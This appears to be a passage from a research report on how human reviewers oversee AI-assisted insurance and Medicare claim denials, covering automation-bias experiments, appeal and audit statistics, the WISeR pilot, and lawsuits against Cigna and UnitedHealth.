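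The bankers moved towards the AI but kept some of their own views, and their final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases. They were three percentage points less accurate than the AI alone, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.23). With so few bankers, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between a loss of about eight points and a gain of about two. The result rules out a much larger loss, but the bankers may still have made the advice less accurate, and there is no sign that they improved it.

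The researchers then gave advice to the bank's customers. Customers followed it more closely when they knew that a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from the AI alone, especially for risky loans. A follow-up online experiment suggested that the banker's presence made people more comfortable with the advice, rather than convincing them it was more accurate.

If claimants react like these customers, a reviewer's name on a letter could make wrong denials more persuasive without making them less common, which should worry anyone who relies on appeals to correct denials. However, no one in this experiment was refused money, and a person who has just lost cover may be harder to reassure.

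### Experts who changed a right answer to a wrong one

The clearest demonstrations of automation bias come from medical imaging. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

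| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is in effect a detection rate. Even very experienced radiologists caught fewer than half of the errors. But the researchers invented the suggestions, and real software may make mistakes that are easier or harder to spot.

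In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a working AI system with its own natural mistakes. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with the AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they judged half of the images under time pressure.

The AI improved the experts' performance overall. But in 7% of the AI-aided judgements, an expert whose first estimate was on the right side of a clinical threshold followed a wrong AI estimate to the wrong side. The rate among wrong AI estimates was higher, because the 7% is a share of all AI-aided judgements, including those in which the AI was right. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between two estimates of the same image, since the AI round always came second and the experts never repeated the task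 unaided.

The researchers also measured anchoring, the pull that a number exerts on a later estimate. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If an adjuster values storm damage at €10,000, the software estimates €6,000 and the adjuster settles on €8,000, the adjuster has given the software's figure a weight of 0.5. The pathologists gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own, and more under time pressure. This can be reasonable, because the average of two good, independent estimates is usually more accurate than either one. It becomes a mistake when the advice is poor, or when both estimates rest on the same evidence, as with the radiologists.

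### When people follow too much and when too little

Radiologists accepted wrong suggestions in Dratsch's experiment and gave too little weight to good ones in Agarwal's, so the profession alone doesn't determine which error appears. Dratsch's radiologists saw a single suggested category after ten correct suggestions in a row, while Agarwal's saw probabilities and had to interpret them themselves. A claims screen that proposes "deny" is closer to Dratsch's setup.

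The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to fix a wrong label if the correction took extra work or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI. People are therefore likely to agree with the software more often when the screen makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, whatever the quality of the software.

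People who are confident in their own judgement tend to make the opposite error and reject correct advice. In Rosbach's experiment, experts with more experience and more confidence in their unaided answers relied less on the AI. That protects a claimant when the software is wrong, but it leads to needless reversals when the software is right, as it did among the online fact-checkers who overruled correct advice from an AI.

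Overseers also bring their own biases. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which analyses real bail decisions rather than an experiment, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They appeared to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events. A claims reviewer who has just uncovered a staged accident might overreact by seeing fraud in the next few honest claims.

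The variation between judges suggests that an insurer should measure each reviewer separately, because a department's average could hide a few people whose overrides nearly always improve the decision.

### Whether experts do better in their real work

Many of the older experiments used people with no stake in the answer. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and no bias in four others. In several of the nine, the participants were online workers paid to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. When experts did a task from their own work, the evidence for bias was much weaker or absent.

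That is partly encouraging for insurers, because an adjuster who has handled roof claims for ten years cares more about the answer than someone paid per click. But the survey compares only a few studies, which differed in much more than their participants. The radiologists in Dratsch's study were experts doing a familiar task, and their accuracy still fell sharply when the suggestions were wrong.

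Real work can also recreate the conditions that made online workers careless. A reviewer with a daily quota has the same incentive they had to finish as many tasks as possible.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's is among the better-supported remedies that researchers have tested. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which draws on earlier research with people, reports that this reduces over-reliance. The technique is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts the habit of accepting whatever is on the screen.

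Recording an answer before seeing the AI's doesn't remove the machine's influence. The German bankers did this and still moved towards the AI's answer. But recording an answer first does leave the record of independent judgement that an inspector would want to see.

Deciding first takes longer, because the nurse has to read the file without help. A reviewer who has already committed to a wrong answer may also be reluctant to change it. Deciding first therefore suits denials better than routine approvals, because denials are where an insurer should worry most about a reviewer who agrees too easily.

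### Explanations

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, though software vendors often offer explanations as the way to prevent blind trust. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone, but can increase it otherwise.

Suppose a tool recommends refusing a water-damage claim. If it cites the exclusion on page 12 of the policy and the sentence in the plumber's report that triggers it, an adjuster can check both in a minute. If it lists "property age" and "claim history" as the main factors, the adjuster learns what influenced the model but still can't tell whether the pipe burst suddenly. The page reference helps in much the same way as the tool that helped people review court files.

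In an experiment on referring patients for glaucoma, an eye disease, the AI's explanations improved people's decisions, but people using the AI still did worse than the AI alone. Only 2.3% of participants preferred the AI without explanations, according to *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024). Claims reviewers will probably ask for explanations whether or not these help them catch errors, so an insurer can't tell from the popularity of explanations whether they work.

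### Training and time

Participants in these experiments got better training than many employees ever do, but they still used the machine's advice badly. Agarwal's radiologists watched a video, read about the AI's past performance, studied 50 examples of its output and had to pass a comprehension test. Even so, they combined its predictions badly with their own readings. Dell'Acqua's recruiters practised with their tool on eight applicants and learned after each one whether they had been right, yet they went on to override good advice. Neither experiment had an untrained group, so the training may have prevented worse mistakes.

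The radiologists apparently lacked practice in judging how much the AI added to what they had already seen. An insurer could teach this skill with old claims whose correct outcome is known, but only if it also knows where its software tends to go wrong. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* notes that many insurers don't document the accuracy of the models they deploy. Without that information, their reviewers can't learn how far to trust the software.

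More time helps in some respects. Under time pressure, Rosbach's pathologists did not change right answers to wrong ones more often, but when they did, their answers were further from the truth. In a claims department, that could mean larger underpayments rather than more of them. *Check the box!*, an experiment on selecting job applicants, found that how thoroughly people verified the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions, so extra time is useful only if reviewers spend it examining the evidence.

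Little is known about how much time insurers' reviewers have. Researchers quoted in Becker's Payer Issues' *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say* want to see how long people spend on files that end in a denial, a figure insurers have not shared.

### Answering for the process or the result

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports the classic experiment on accountability. Students did simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than the others.

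In a 1999 review of research on accountability in general, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that it encourages careful, self-critical thought mainly when people know in advance that they will have to explain themselves. The person they answer to should also care about accuracy, hold an opinion they don't know, and ask how they reached the decision, not only how it turned out. People who already know what their audience wants to hear tend to say it.

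A reviewer whose manager praises fast agreement with the software is held accountable for the wrong thing. Under process accountability, a supervisor would ask whether the reviewer opened the surgeon's letter and what in it supported a shorter stay. A supervisor who holds the reviewer accountable for results would instead count the denials that an expert later found to be wrong. That is a fairer test of what matters to claimants, but the findings arrive late, and a careful reviewer can be unlucky with a few hard cases.

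Newer evidence gives little support to paying for accuracy, the simplest form of accountability for results. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, and it made no significant difference. The radiologists were probably trying already, and people can't correct mistakes they don't know they are making, even when they are paid to.

Accountability could even lead people to reject correct advice. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla based the experiment in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* on the idea that people under closer scrutiny examine advice more critically, and may then hold an algorithm's known imperfections against it more than they would a human adviser's. If that happens in claims, a nurse who has to defend every denial might start to reverse correct denials as well, because she doesn't have to defend approvals.

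## What appeal and audit figures show about wrong denials

There is no published experiment on planted errors at an insurer, so most of the evidence about real denials comes from appeals and audits. Appeals give an overturn rate, the share of appealed denials that are reversed. Auditors take a sample of denials, including ones nobody appealed, and decide each case again.

In Medicare Advantage, insurers reverse about 80% of the prior authorization denials that patients or doctors appeal. A federal audit of requests denied during one week in 2019 found that about 13% had met Medicare's coverage rules. Both figures can be right because only about one in nine denials is appealed.

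### Denials, appeals and reversals

The broadest figures come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), which uses data that insurers must report to the Medicare agency. About a quarter of the denials it counts were partial, meaning the insurer approved only some of what the doctor asked for, such as 10 of 14 therapy sessions.

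*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers 19 large insurers and one kind of care, short stays in skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after leaving hospital. Awesome Capital's *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today article, gives the counts behind the inspector general's percentages.

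KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports figures for people who buy their own insurance through the federal website HealthCare.gov. The figures cover bills for care that patients have already received.

| Decisions | Total | Denied | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Reversals as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2024 | 52.8 million | 4.1 million (7.7%) | About 470,000 (11.5%) | About 380,000 (80.7%) | 9.3% |
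| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing stays, 19 insurers, June 2024 | About 109,400 | About 13,500 (12%) | 2,445 (18%) | 2,313 (95%) | 17% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorization, fiscal year 2022 | 260,986 | 72,029 (27.6%) | About 4,600 (6.4%) | 1,323 (28.7%) | 1.8% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, in-network claims, 2024 | 451 million | About 85 million (19%) | At least 262,982 (0.3%) | About 89,000 to 97,000 (34–37%) | 0.1% |

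The last row has a range because KFF's figures don't quite agree. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of appealed denials, but its count of 165,863 upheld denials comes to 63%. On either figure, appeals reversed roughly one in 900 of all denials.

That doesn't make HealthCare.gov insurers more accurate than Medicare Advantage insurers. The HealthCare.gov figures don't count a denial if an insurer rejects a bill because the clinic misspelled the patient's name, then pays once the clinic corrects it. Only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for in-network denials concerned medical necessity, while 25% were administrative and 36% were "other".

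External review should be a better test, because the insurer no longer judges its own decision. HealthCare.gov patients requested at least 5,881 external reviews in 2024, about 4% of the denials that insurers had upheld. Nobody can calculate how many succeeded, because the Medicare agency withholds any count below ten from the figures it publishes. KFF cites a study of four states that publish their decisions, in which external reviewers overturned almost half of the denials they considered and 30% of those for cancer genetic tests. Those patients had already lost one appeal and chose to continue, so they are even less typical than people who file a first appeal.

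### What an overturn rate can show

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials. Patients appeal 100 of them (10%), and the insurer reverses 80 of those (80%). It has reversed 8% of its denials and confirmed 2%, and nobody has re-examined the other 90%.

If all 900 unappealed denials were correct, the insurer was wrong in at most 10% of its denials. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it was wrong in 80%. The overturn rate is the same in both cases.

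The true share of denials that are wrong is probably well below 80%, because people don't appeal at random. A surgeon with a scan showing that an operation is needed has more reason to appeal than one who requested an expensive operation on weak evidence. But some patients with good cases are too ill to appeal or don't know they can. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert.

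Even the 80 reversals weren't all mistakes by the first reviewer. Perhaps in 30 of them the surgeon's office forgot to attach the scan and sent it with the appeal. The first reviewer was then right to refuse on the evidence in the file, although the patient needed the operation all along and faced the same delay as if the reviewer had made a mistake. An insurer that wants to know whether its reviewers catch bad recommendations needs to separate those 30 cases from the other 50.

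Insurers can also have their own reasons to reverse a denial. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and being overruled there hurts the plan's star rating, the public quality score for Medicare plans. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals may prefer to reverse the denials that are appealed. A 95% overturn rate could therefore reflect a policy of conceding appeals as well as bad initial decisions.

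UnitedHealth received 42% of the appeals over skilled nursing stays and reversed the denial in 99.7% of them. The other 18 insurers together reversed about 91% of the denials appealed to them, so UnitedHealth alone can't explain the high overall rate, although the MedPage Today article attributes it mostly to that company.

Among other kinds of care after a hospital stay, insurers denied 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 54% for inpatient rehabilitation, compared with 12% for skilled nursing. On appeal, they reversed only 36% and 43% of those denials, respectively. A low overturn rate may mean that the first decisions were sounder, or that the insurer was less willing to approve expensive care, since an insurer can lower its rate by rejecting more appeals.

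For these reasons, the inspector general's conclusion is narrower than some readers take it to be. The investigators took the 95% as a sign that some patients had been refused care they needed, and they worried about the denials that nobody appealed. They also acknowledged that their data can't show whether particular denials were inappropriate, according to Healthcare Dive. *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, from LeadingAge, a group that represents care providers, goes further, concluding that the first decisions were often wrong. For skilled nursing, that seems the most likely explanation for the appealed cases, but confirming it requires a review of the files, which the inspector general plans to do.

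Similar caution applies to a lawsuit described in Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model*. The plaintiffs infer that an insurer's software has a high error rate because more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed.

### Ombudsmen in Britain and Australia

A British driver or homeowner who can't settle a dispute with an insurer can take it to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The Australian equivalent is the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA). Both publish figures on how complaints end, and for motor, home and life insurance these figures are the nearest counterpart to American appeal data.

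The word "uphold" can mean opposite outcomes for the claimant. The patient loses when an American insurer upholds a denial, while the customer wins when the British ombudsman upholds a complaint.

An uphold rate is also a poor measure of wrong denials, though for different reasons from the American figures. The ombudsman may uphold a complaint because the insurer answered late or handled the claim badly, even if it was right to deny the claim. In Australia, many complaints are settled before AFCA decides who was right. In both countries, customers normally have to complain to the insurer first, so mistakes the insurer corrects then don't appear in the ombudsman's figures. A headline uphold rate also doesn't show whether software proposed the decision or whether an adjuster questioned it.

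### An audit that reopened the files

The inspector general's earlier study, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2022), avoided the problem of who appeals by sampling from all denials. Investigators obtained a list of every denial that 15 of the largest insurers issued between 1 and 7 June 2019. These insurers covered nearly 80% of people in Medicare Advantage. The investigators randomly sampled 250 prior authorization denials and 250 refusals to pay for care already given. They dropped 70 cases that didn't belong, such as exact duplicates, which left 247 prior authorization denials and 183 payment refusals.

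Experts in medical billing and Medicare's rules checked each file. If the case depended on medical need, a physician also read the records. If that physician thought the patient needed the service, a panel of three discussed the case and had to agree before it could count against the insurer. A billing expert then checked that the request met the other coverage rules.

| | Prior authorization denials | Payment denials |
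|---|---|---|
| Eligible denials in the week | 12,273 | 160,378 |
| Files examined | 247 | 183 |
| Denials of requests that met the rules | 13.3% (1,631) | 18.1% (28,949) |
| 95% confidence interval | 8.9–19.3% | 11.7–26.8% |
| Of these, reversed within three months | 343 | 10,140 |

The counts in the last three rows are estimates for the whole week, projected from the sample. They suggest that only about a fifth of the wrongly refused prior authorization requests had been corrected after three months. Counting only reversals would have missed the rest. In the sample, insurers reversed every wrong prior authorization denial that anyone appealed, so the patients who lost out were those who didn't appeal.

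Insurers often refused prior authorization by applying their own clinical criteria, which weren't in Medicare's rules. One denied an MRI to a 69-year-old whose hand was still weak and painful five months after a fall, because the patient hadn't had an X-ray first. The physicians pointed out that an X-ray may not show the kind of injury the doctor was looking for. A reviewer who checked only whether the insurer's criteria supported the denial would have approved the denial, and an AI tool trained on those criteria would probably have recommended it.

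Payment denials had more ordinary causes. One insurer refused to pay for a cancer patient's radiation treatment because a reviewer overlooked an approval already in the file, and the provider went unpaid for a while. At another insurer, staff were supposed to check by hand any claims from providers with several tax numbers, but a programming mistake stopped the system from sending them those claims. Unlike the reviewer's slip, this mistake could repeat until someone noticed it, and it may have affected 163 other payments.

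According to HHS OIG, insurers' clinical staff review prior authorization requests, so a person had probably seen most of the prior authorization denials in the audit. In one case, an insurer's medical director refused an MRI for a 91-year-old with worsening back pain, and the panel disagreed. Insurers' staff review only some payment claims by hand. HHS OIG doesn't give the percentage of wrong denials of either kind that had passed human review. The audit is good evidence that wrong denials get past human reviewers, but it can't show how often reviewers catch them.

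The auditors measured the errors that remained after review. Suppose software had proposed all the prior authorization denials and reviewers wrongly reversed 2% of the correct ones. An error rate of 13.3% among the final denials could then mean that the software was wrong 13% of the time and reviewers caught none of its mistakes, or that it was wrong 23% of the time and reviewers caught half of them. To tell which, the auditors would have needed the software's original recommendation in every case, including those a reviewer overrode.

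The audit is also old, and some of its "wrong" denials may have been allowed at the time. The Medicare agency told the investigators that insurers could add criteria that didn't contradict its own, but it didn't clearly explain which criteria those were. Since 2024, insurers have had to follow traditional Medicare's criteria where those are fully established. That should have prevented some denials of this kind, though insurers' wider use of AI may have caused others. The 13% figure is a reasonable starting point for an insurer planning its own audit, but not an estimate of today's error rate.

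### The WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorization, but on 1 January 2026 it began a six-year test of it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, a private company in each state uses AI to check requests against Medicare's existing coverage rules. The 13 services in the test include spinal injections for pain and skin substitutes for wounds, which the government considers prone to fraud or misuse. Emergency care is exempt.

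A doctor can either request approval in advance or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The second option avoids the wait, but the bill may go unpaid.

The AI may not make the final decision against payment; an appropriately licensed clinician has to recommend it. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the pilot, reports that Cohere Health, the company for Texas, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals, never to deny care. This approve-or-refer design is common among private insurers. But little is public about how the companies' systems work, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complains. The published descriptions also don't show how long clinicians spend on a file or what they see before deciding.

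The payment terms have drawn the most criticism. Medicare pays each company "a percentage of the savings associated with averted wasteful, inappropriate care", as quoted by Mondaq. The agency has also said it will penalise companies for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026).

Whether the penalties offset the reward depends on how often mistakes are discovered. Suppose a company earns $100 for each denial that stands. If a wrong denial has a 5% chance of being reversed, the company earns $95 on average from each one, and the fine for each reversal would have to exceed $1,900 to make wrong denials unprofitable. Since so few patients appeal, the agency would do better to check a random sample of denials itself.

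The best results so far are in a research letter that Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published in October. They compared how service use changed in the six states and in the rest of the country from January to June 2026. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% from their earlier level, and the other services by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that didn't yet require approval, which makes it more likely that the new requirement caused the fall.

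Neprash said that they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may never have led to a denial, because a doctor who finds the forms too much trouble may stop offering the injection, leaving the patient with nothing to appeal. The study also measures the effect of requiring approval, not the effect of using AI to process it. Measuring the effect of AI would have required a comparison with states that had the same requirement but where people processed the requests without AI.

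The early months were difficult, whether or not the decisions were accurate. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher, drove two and a half hours for his injections in February, learned on arrival that he needed approval, and had to make the trip again about a month later. Federal and company officials in Texas estimated that companies approved only 62% of requests at the first attempt, though some of the others may just have lacked a document. Records that EFF obtained through a lawsuit show that within three months the agency had asked at least four of the six companies for information or corrective plans.

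The official who runs the programme says it aims to cut inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care. Senate Democrats tried to end it but failed in the summer, and the agency plans to add more services.

### What insurers would have to publish

None of these data sets separates AI-assisted denials from others. The Medicare Advantage figures also don't show which service the insurer refused, because insurers report totals for each contract with Medicare. The Medicare agency is testing more detailed reports this year and expects to require them from every plan in 2027. The inspector general wants data on each request, including the type of service and any contractor that handled it. Washington State's insurers must report the share of their denials that were AI-assisted, but that won't show how many were wrong.

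The closest thing to evidence of software's influence so far is which contractor handled a request. NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, processed half of the requests for skilled nursing stays. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers did the work themselves and 9% at other contractors, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials. But knowing the contractor doesn't establish whether software influenced a case. The mix of patients may also differ. Insurers and their contractors refused 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% from everyone else, so a contractor with more nursing home residents would have a higher denial rate even if it judged every case by the same standard as the others.

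To settle the question, insurers would need to publish, with patients' names removed, a record of each request that included:

- the service, and whether the refusal was medical or administrative
- what the software recommended, if anything, and which version made the recommendation
- whether a person reviewed the case before the decision, what they opened and whether they changed the result
- whether anyone appealed, what new evidence they sent and how the appeal ended

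Even these records would not cover denials that nobody appealed. Independent experts would have to re-examine a random sample of decisions without knowing which ones involved AI. The sample would have to include approvals so that the experts could also count wrongful payments and mistaken reversals. It would also need to be much larger than the inspector general's. The experts would need about 1,800 denials that involved AI and 1,800 that did not to reliably tell an error rate of 13% from one of 10%.

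The comparison would also have to be between similar requests. If an insurer used AI only for skilled nursing requests and people alone for long-term care hospitals, its AI-assisted denials could show an overturn rate of 95% and the others 36% because those are the usual rates for the two kinds of care. The best way to avoid this is to assign similar requests at random to reviewers with and without the software's recommendation, as ACHS did with its clinics in Chile.

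## Lawsuits and investigations into how denials were reviewed

Lawsuits can reveal facts that the published figures leave out, such as what a reviewer saw before signing a denial and what the employer rewarded. Three American cases about health coverage have revealed some of these facts. In one, an insurer's doctors signed denials in batches. Another concerns staff who worked with software that predicted when patients could go home. In the third, the government accused a company of denying claims with no individual review.

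None of the three cases has gone to trial. The main rulings so far came early, when a judge assumes that most of the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides whether they would then have a case. Insurers can learn from these rulings what the law would require if those claims were true, but the rulings don't establish what happened.

### Denials signed in batches

The health insurer Cigna has used a process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") for large numbers of cheap tests and treatments. Software compares the diagnosis code on the bill with Cigna's list of diagnoses that justify the test, and approves a claim that matches. A claim that doesn't match goes to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna, to sign the denial.

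By this description, PxDx is a set of fixed rules, not a predictive model. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using the process to decide whether certain services were medically necessary.

Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that the company's medical directors signed denials in bulk without seeing patient records (*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, 2023). "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

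The best-known figure in ProPublica's article is that doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case. ProPublica attributes this figure to internal documents but doesn't show how it was calculated. The same documents list more than 300,000 PxDx denials over two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials would take about 100 hours of doctors' time.

A company spreadsheet allows a rougher check that doesn't depend on the 1.2 seconds. It lists one medical director as rejecting 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If that doctor had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, they would have had less than ten seconds for each claim. That might be enough to compare two codes with a policy, but not to read a patient's history. The check relies on former Cigna doctors, who said the spreadsheet's "PxDx" column counted denials. Cigna didn't answer ProPublica's detailed questions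 about the numbers.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each party summarised its case, Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but offered no other. They wrote that medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". The patient's medical record is not on that list. The two sides therefore disagree about how carefully the doctors worked, but perhaps less about what information they had.

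The best argument from Cigna's lawyers is that the doctors didn't need to read the whole record. If a plan covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the bill shows none of them, the rest of the record may not change the decision. The lawyers added that medical directors would reverse a denial on appeal if the patient or doctor sent evidence that the test was necessary. But Cigna had estimated, in a document ProPublica saw, that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so the other 95% would get no individual review if it began only on appeal.

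Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, was one of the few who persisted. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a patient needs a test to document one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. The second doctor had apparently consulted van Terheyden's records, so the speed of the original sign-off can't fully explain why the denial lasted so long.

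### Why batch denials paid

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the team that built PxDx, told ProPublica that for cheap claims an ordinary review cost more than paying the bill. In an ordinary review, a nurse would screen the claim and a medical director would review it. Former executives said processing a denial this way could cost a few hundred dollars.

In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file. In a presentation that year, its officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list, which let doctors sign denials in bulk, would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna added the test to the list. A full review of each claim would have cost a few hundred dollars, more than the denial saved.

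For this test, PxDx replaced automatic payment, not careful human review. Some of the claims Cigna had been paying may well have been for unnecessary tests, and Muney said the system was meant to stop care that was unneeded or even harmful. The presentation acknowledged that the new denials would create "a negative customer experience" but did not establish how many of them would be wrong.

### What the court has decided about PxDx

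In July 2023, patients filed a proposed class action against Cigna in a federal court in California. They alleged that their plans promised a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna replied that its medical directors did decide, because they were the ones using the system.

Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that letting an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the plan's plain language. He also let the patients pursue a claim under California's rule that only a licensed professional may deny care on medical grounds. He reasoned that, on the alleged facts, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

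This comes close to the European idea of meaningful human involvement, without relying on a statute about AI. But the judge only assumed the 1.2-second figure was true, and Cigna can still try to disprove it.

Cigna won the one point on which the judge looked at evidence. Three of the six named plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, had blamed PxDx for denials that had not gone through it. A Cigna medical officer stated under oath that every PxDx denial comes with a separate letter and that these three had received none. The plaintiffs produced no evidence to the contrary. They had real denials and experienced lawyers and still misidentified the process used, which suggests that an ordinary claimant can tell little from a refusal about how the claim was reviewed.

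The judge also dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits. The remaining claims allege that the way Cigna made its decisions breached its duties to plan members under ERISA and violated California's law on unfair business practices. The patients could win without proving that any test was medically necessary, so a victory might not establish how often the denials were wrong.

The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed one of the three named plaintiffs. Cigna has admitted that it refused to pay for drug tests for one of the remaining two, Randall Rentsch, after a PxDx review in 2016. Further evidence may clarify how its doctors worked. By late August, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and several of its witnesses had testified. The parties proposed that the plaintiffs ask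 by 29 October for permission to represent a class, and that written arguments continue until March 2027. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit in Connecticut is using the same Cigna witnesses.

### A predicted discharge date

NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that processed half of the skilled nursing requests in the inspector general's data, uses a tool called nH Predict, which compares a patient with past patients of similar age, diagnosis and physical ability to estimate how long the patient will need care and when they can go home. The nurse in the earlier rehabilitation example, who saw a prediction of 14 days, would have been using a tool like this.

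Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported for the health news site STAT in November 2023 that managers had told naviHealth staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. On a 14-day stay, that is a little over three hours, so nobody could realistically meet the target for every patient. If managers applied it to an average, a coordinator could still support an extra week for someone with an infected wound, but would need other patients to leave earlier than predicted to offset it.

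UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide for families and care providers, and that doctors decide on coverage using Medicare's criteria. In court, the company has called the idea that the tool makes coverage decisions a "faulty premise".

That could be true even if the tool had a lot of influence. NaviHealth's care coordinators make recommendations about patients' care, and both they and medical directors take part in decisions to end cover. If coordinators recommend ending cover when the predicted date arrives, a doctor could make every final decision but mostly see cases that the prediction had already selected. Whether naviHealth worked this way is in dispute.

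### What the Senate investigators found

Staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained internal documents and denial figures from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. *Refusal of Recovery*, published by the subcommittee's Democratic majority in October 2024, reported that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, denied 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The insurer's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities in 2022 was nine times its 2019 rate.

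UnitedHealth began using nH Predict in July 2019, which fits the plaintiffs' account but doesn't establish that the tool caused the rise. The overall rate includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term care hospitals, where a company witness has stated that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict. The figure for skilled nursing is more relevant, but UnitedHealth changed several parts of its process in those years, and the pandemic changed who needed skilled nursing and which rules applied. The Senate staff found the figures troubling whether software or people had produced the denials.

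Their documents also included a record of a UnitedHealthcare working group that met in December 2022 to explore using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such a model to find and correct weak denials before anyone complained, or to identify the patients least likely to appeal. The record doesn't show which use the company had in mind or whether it built the model.

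### Why the contract claim against UnitedHealth survived

In November 2023, the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs filed a proposed class action in Minnesota against UnitedHealth and naviHealth, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*. They alleged that the companies used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care, and they inferred a high error rate from the share of appeals that succeeded.

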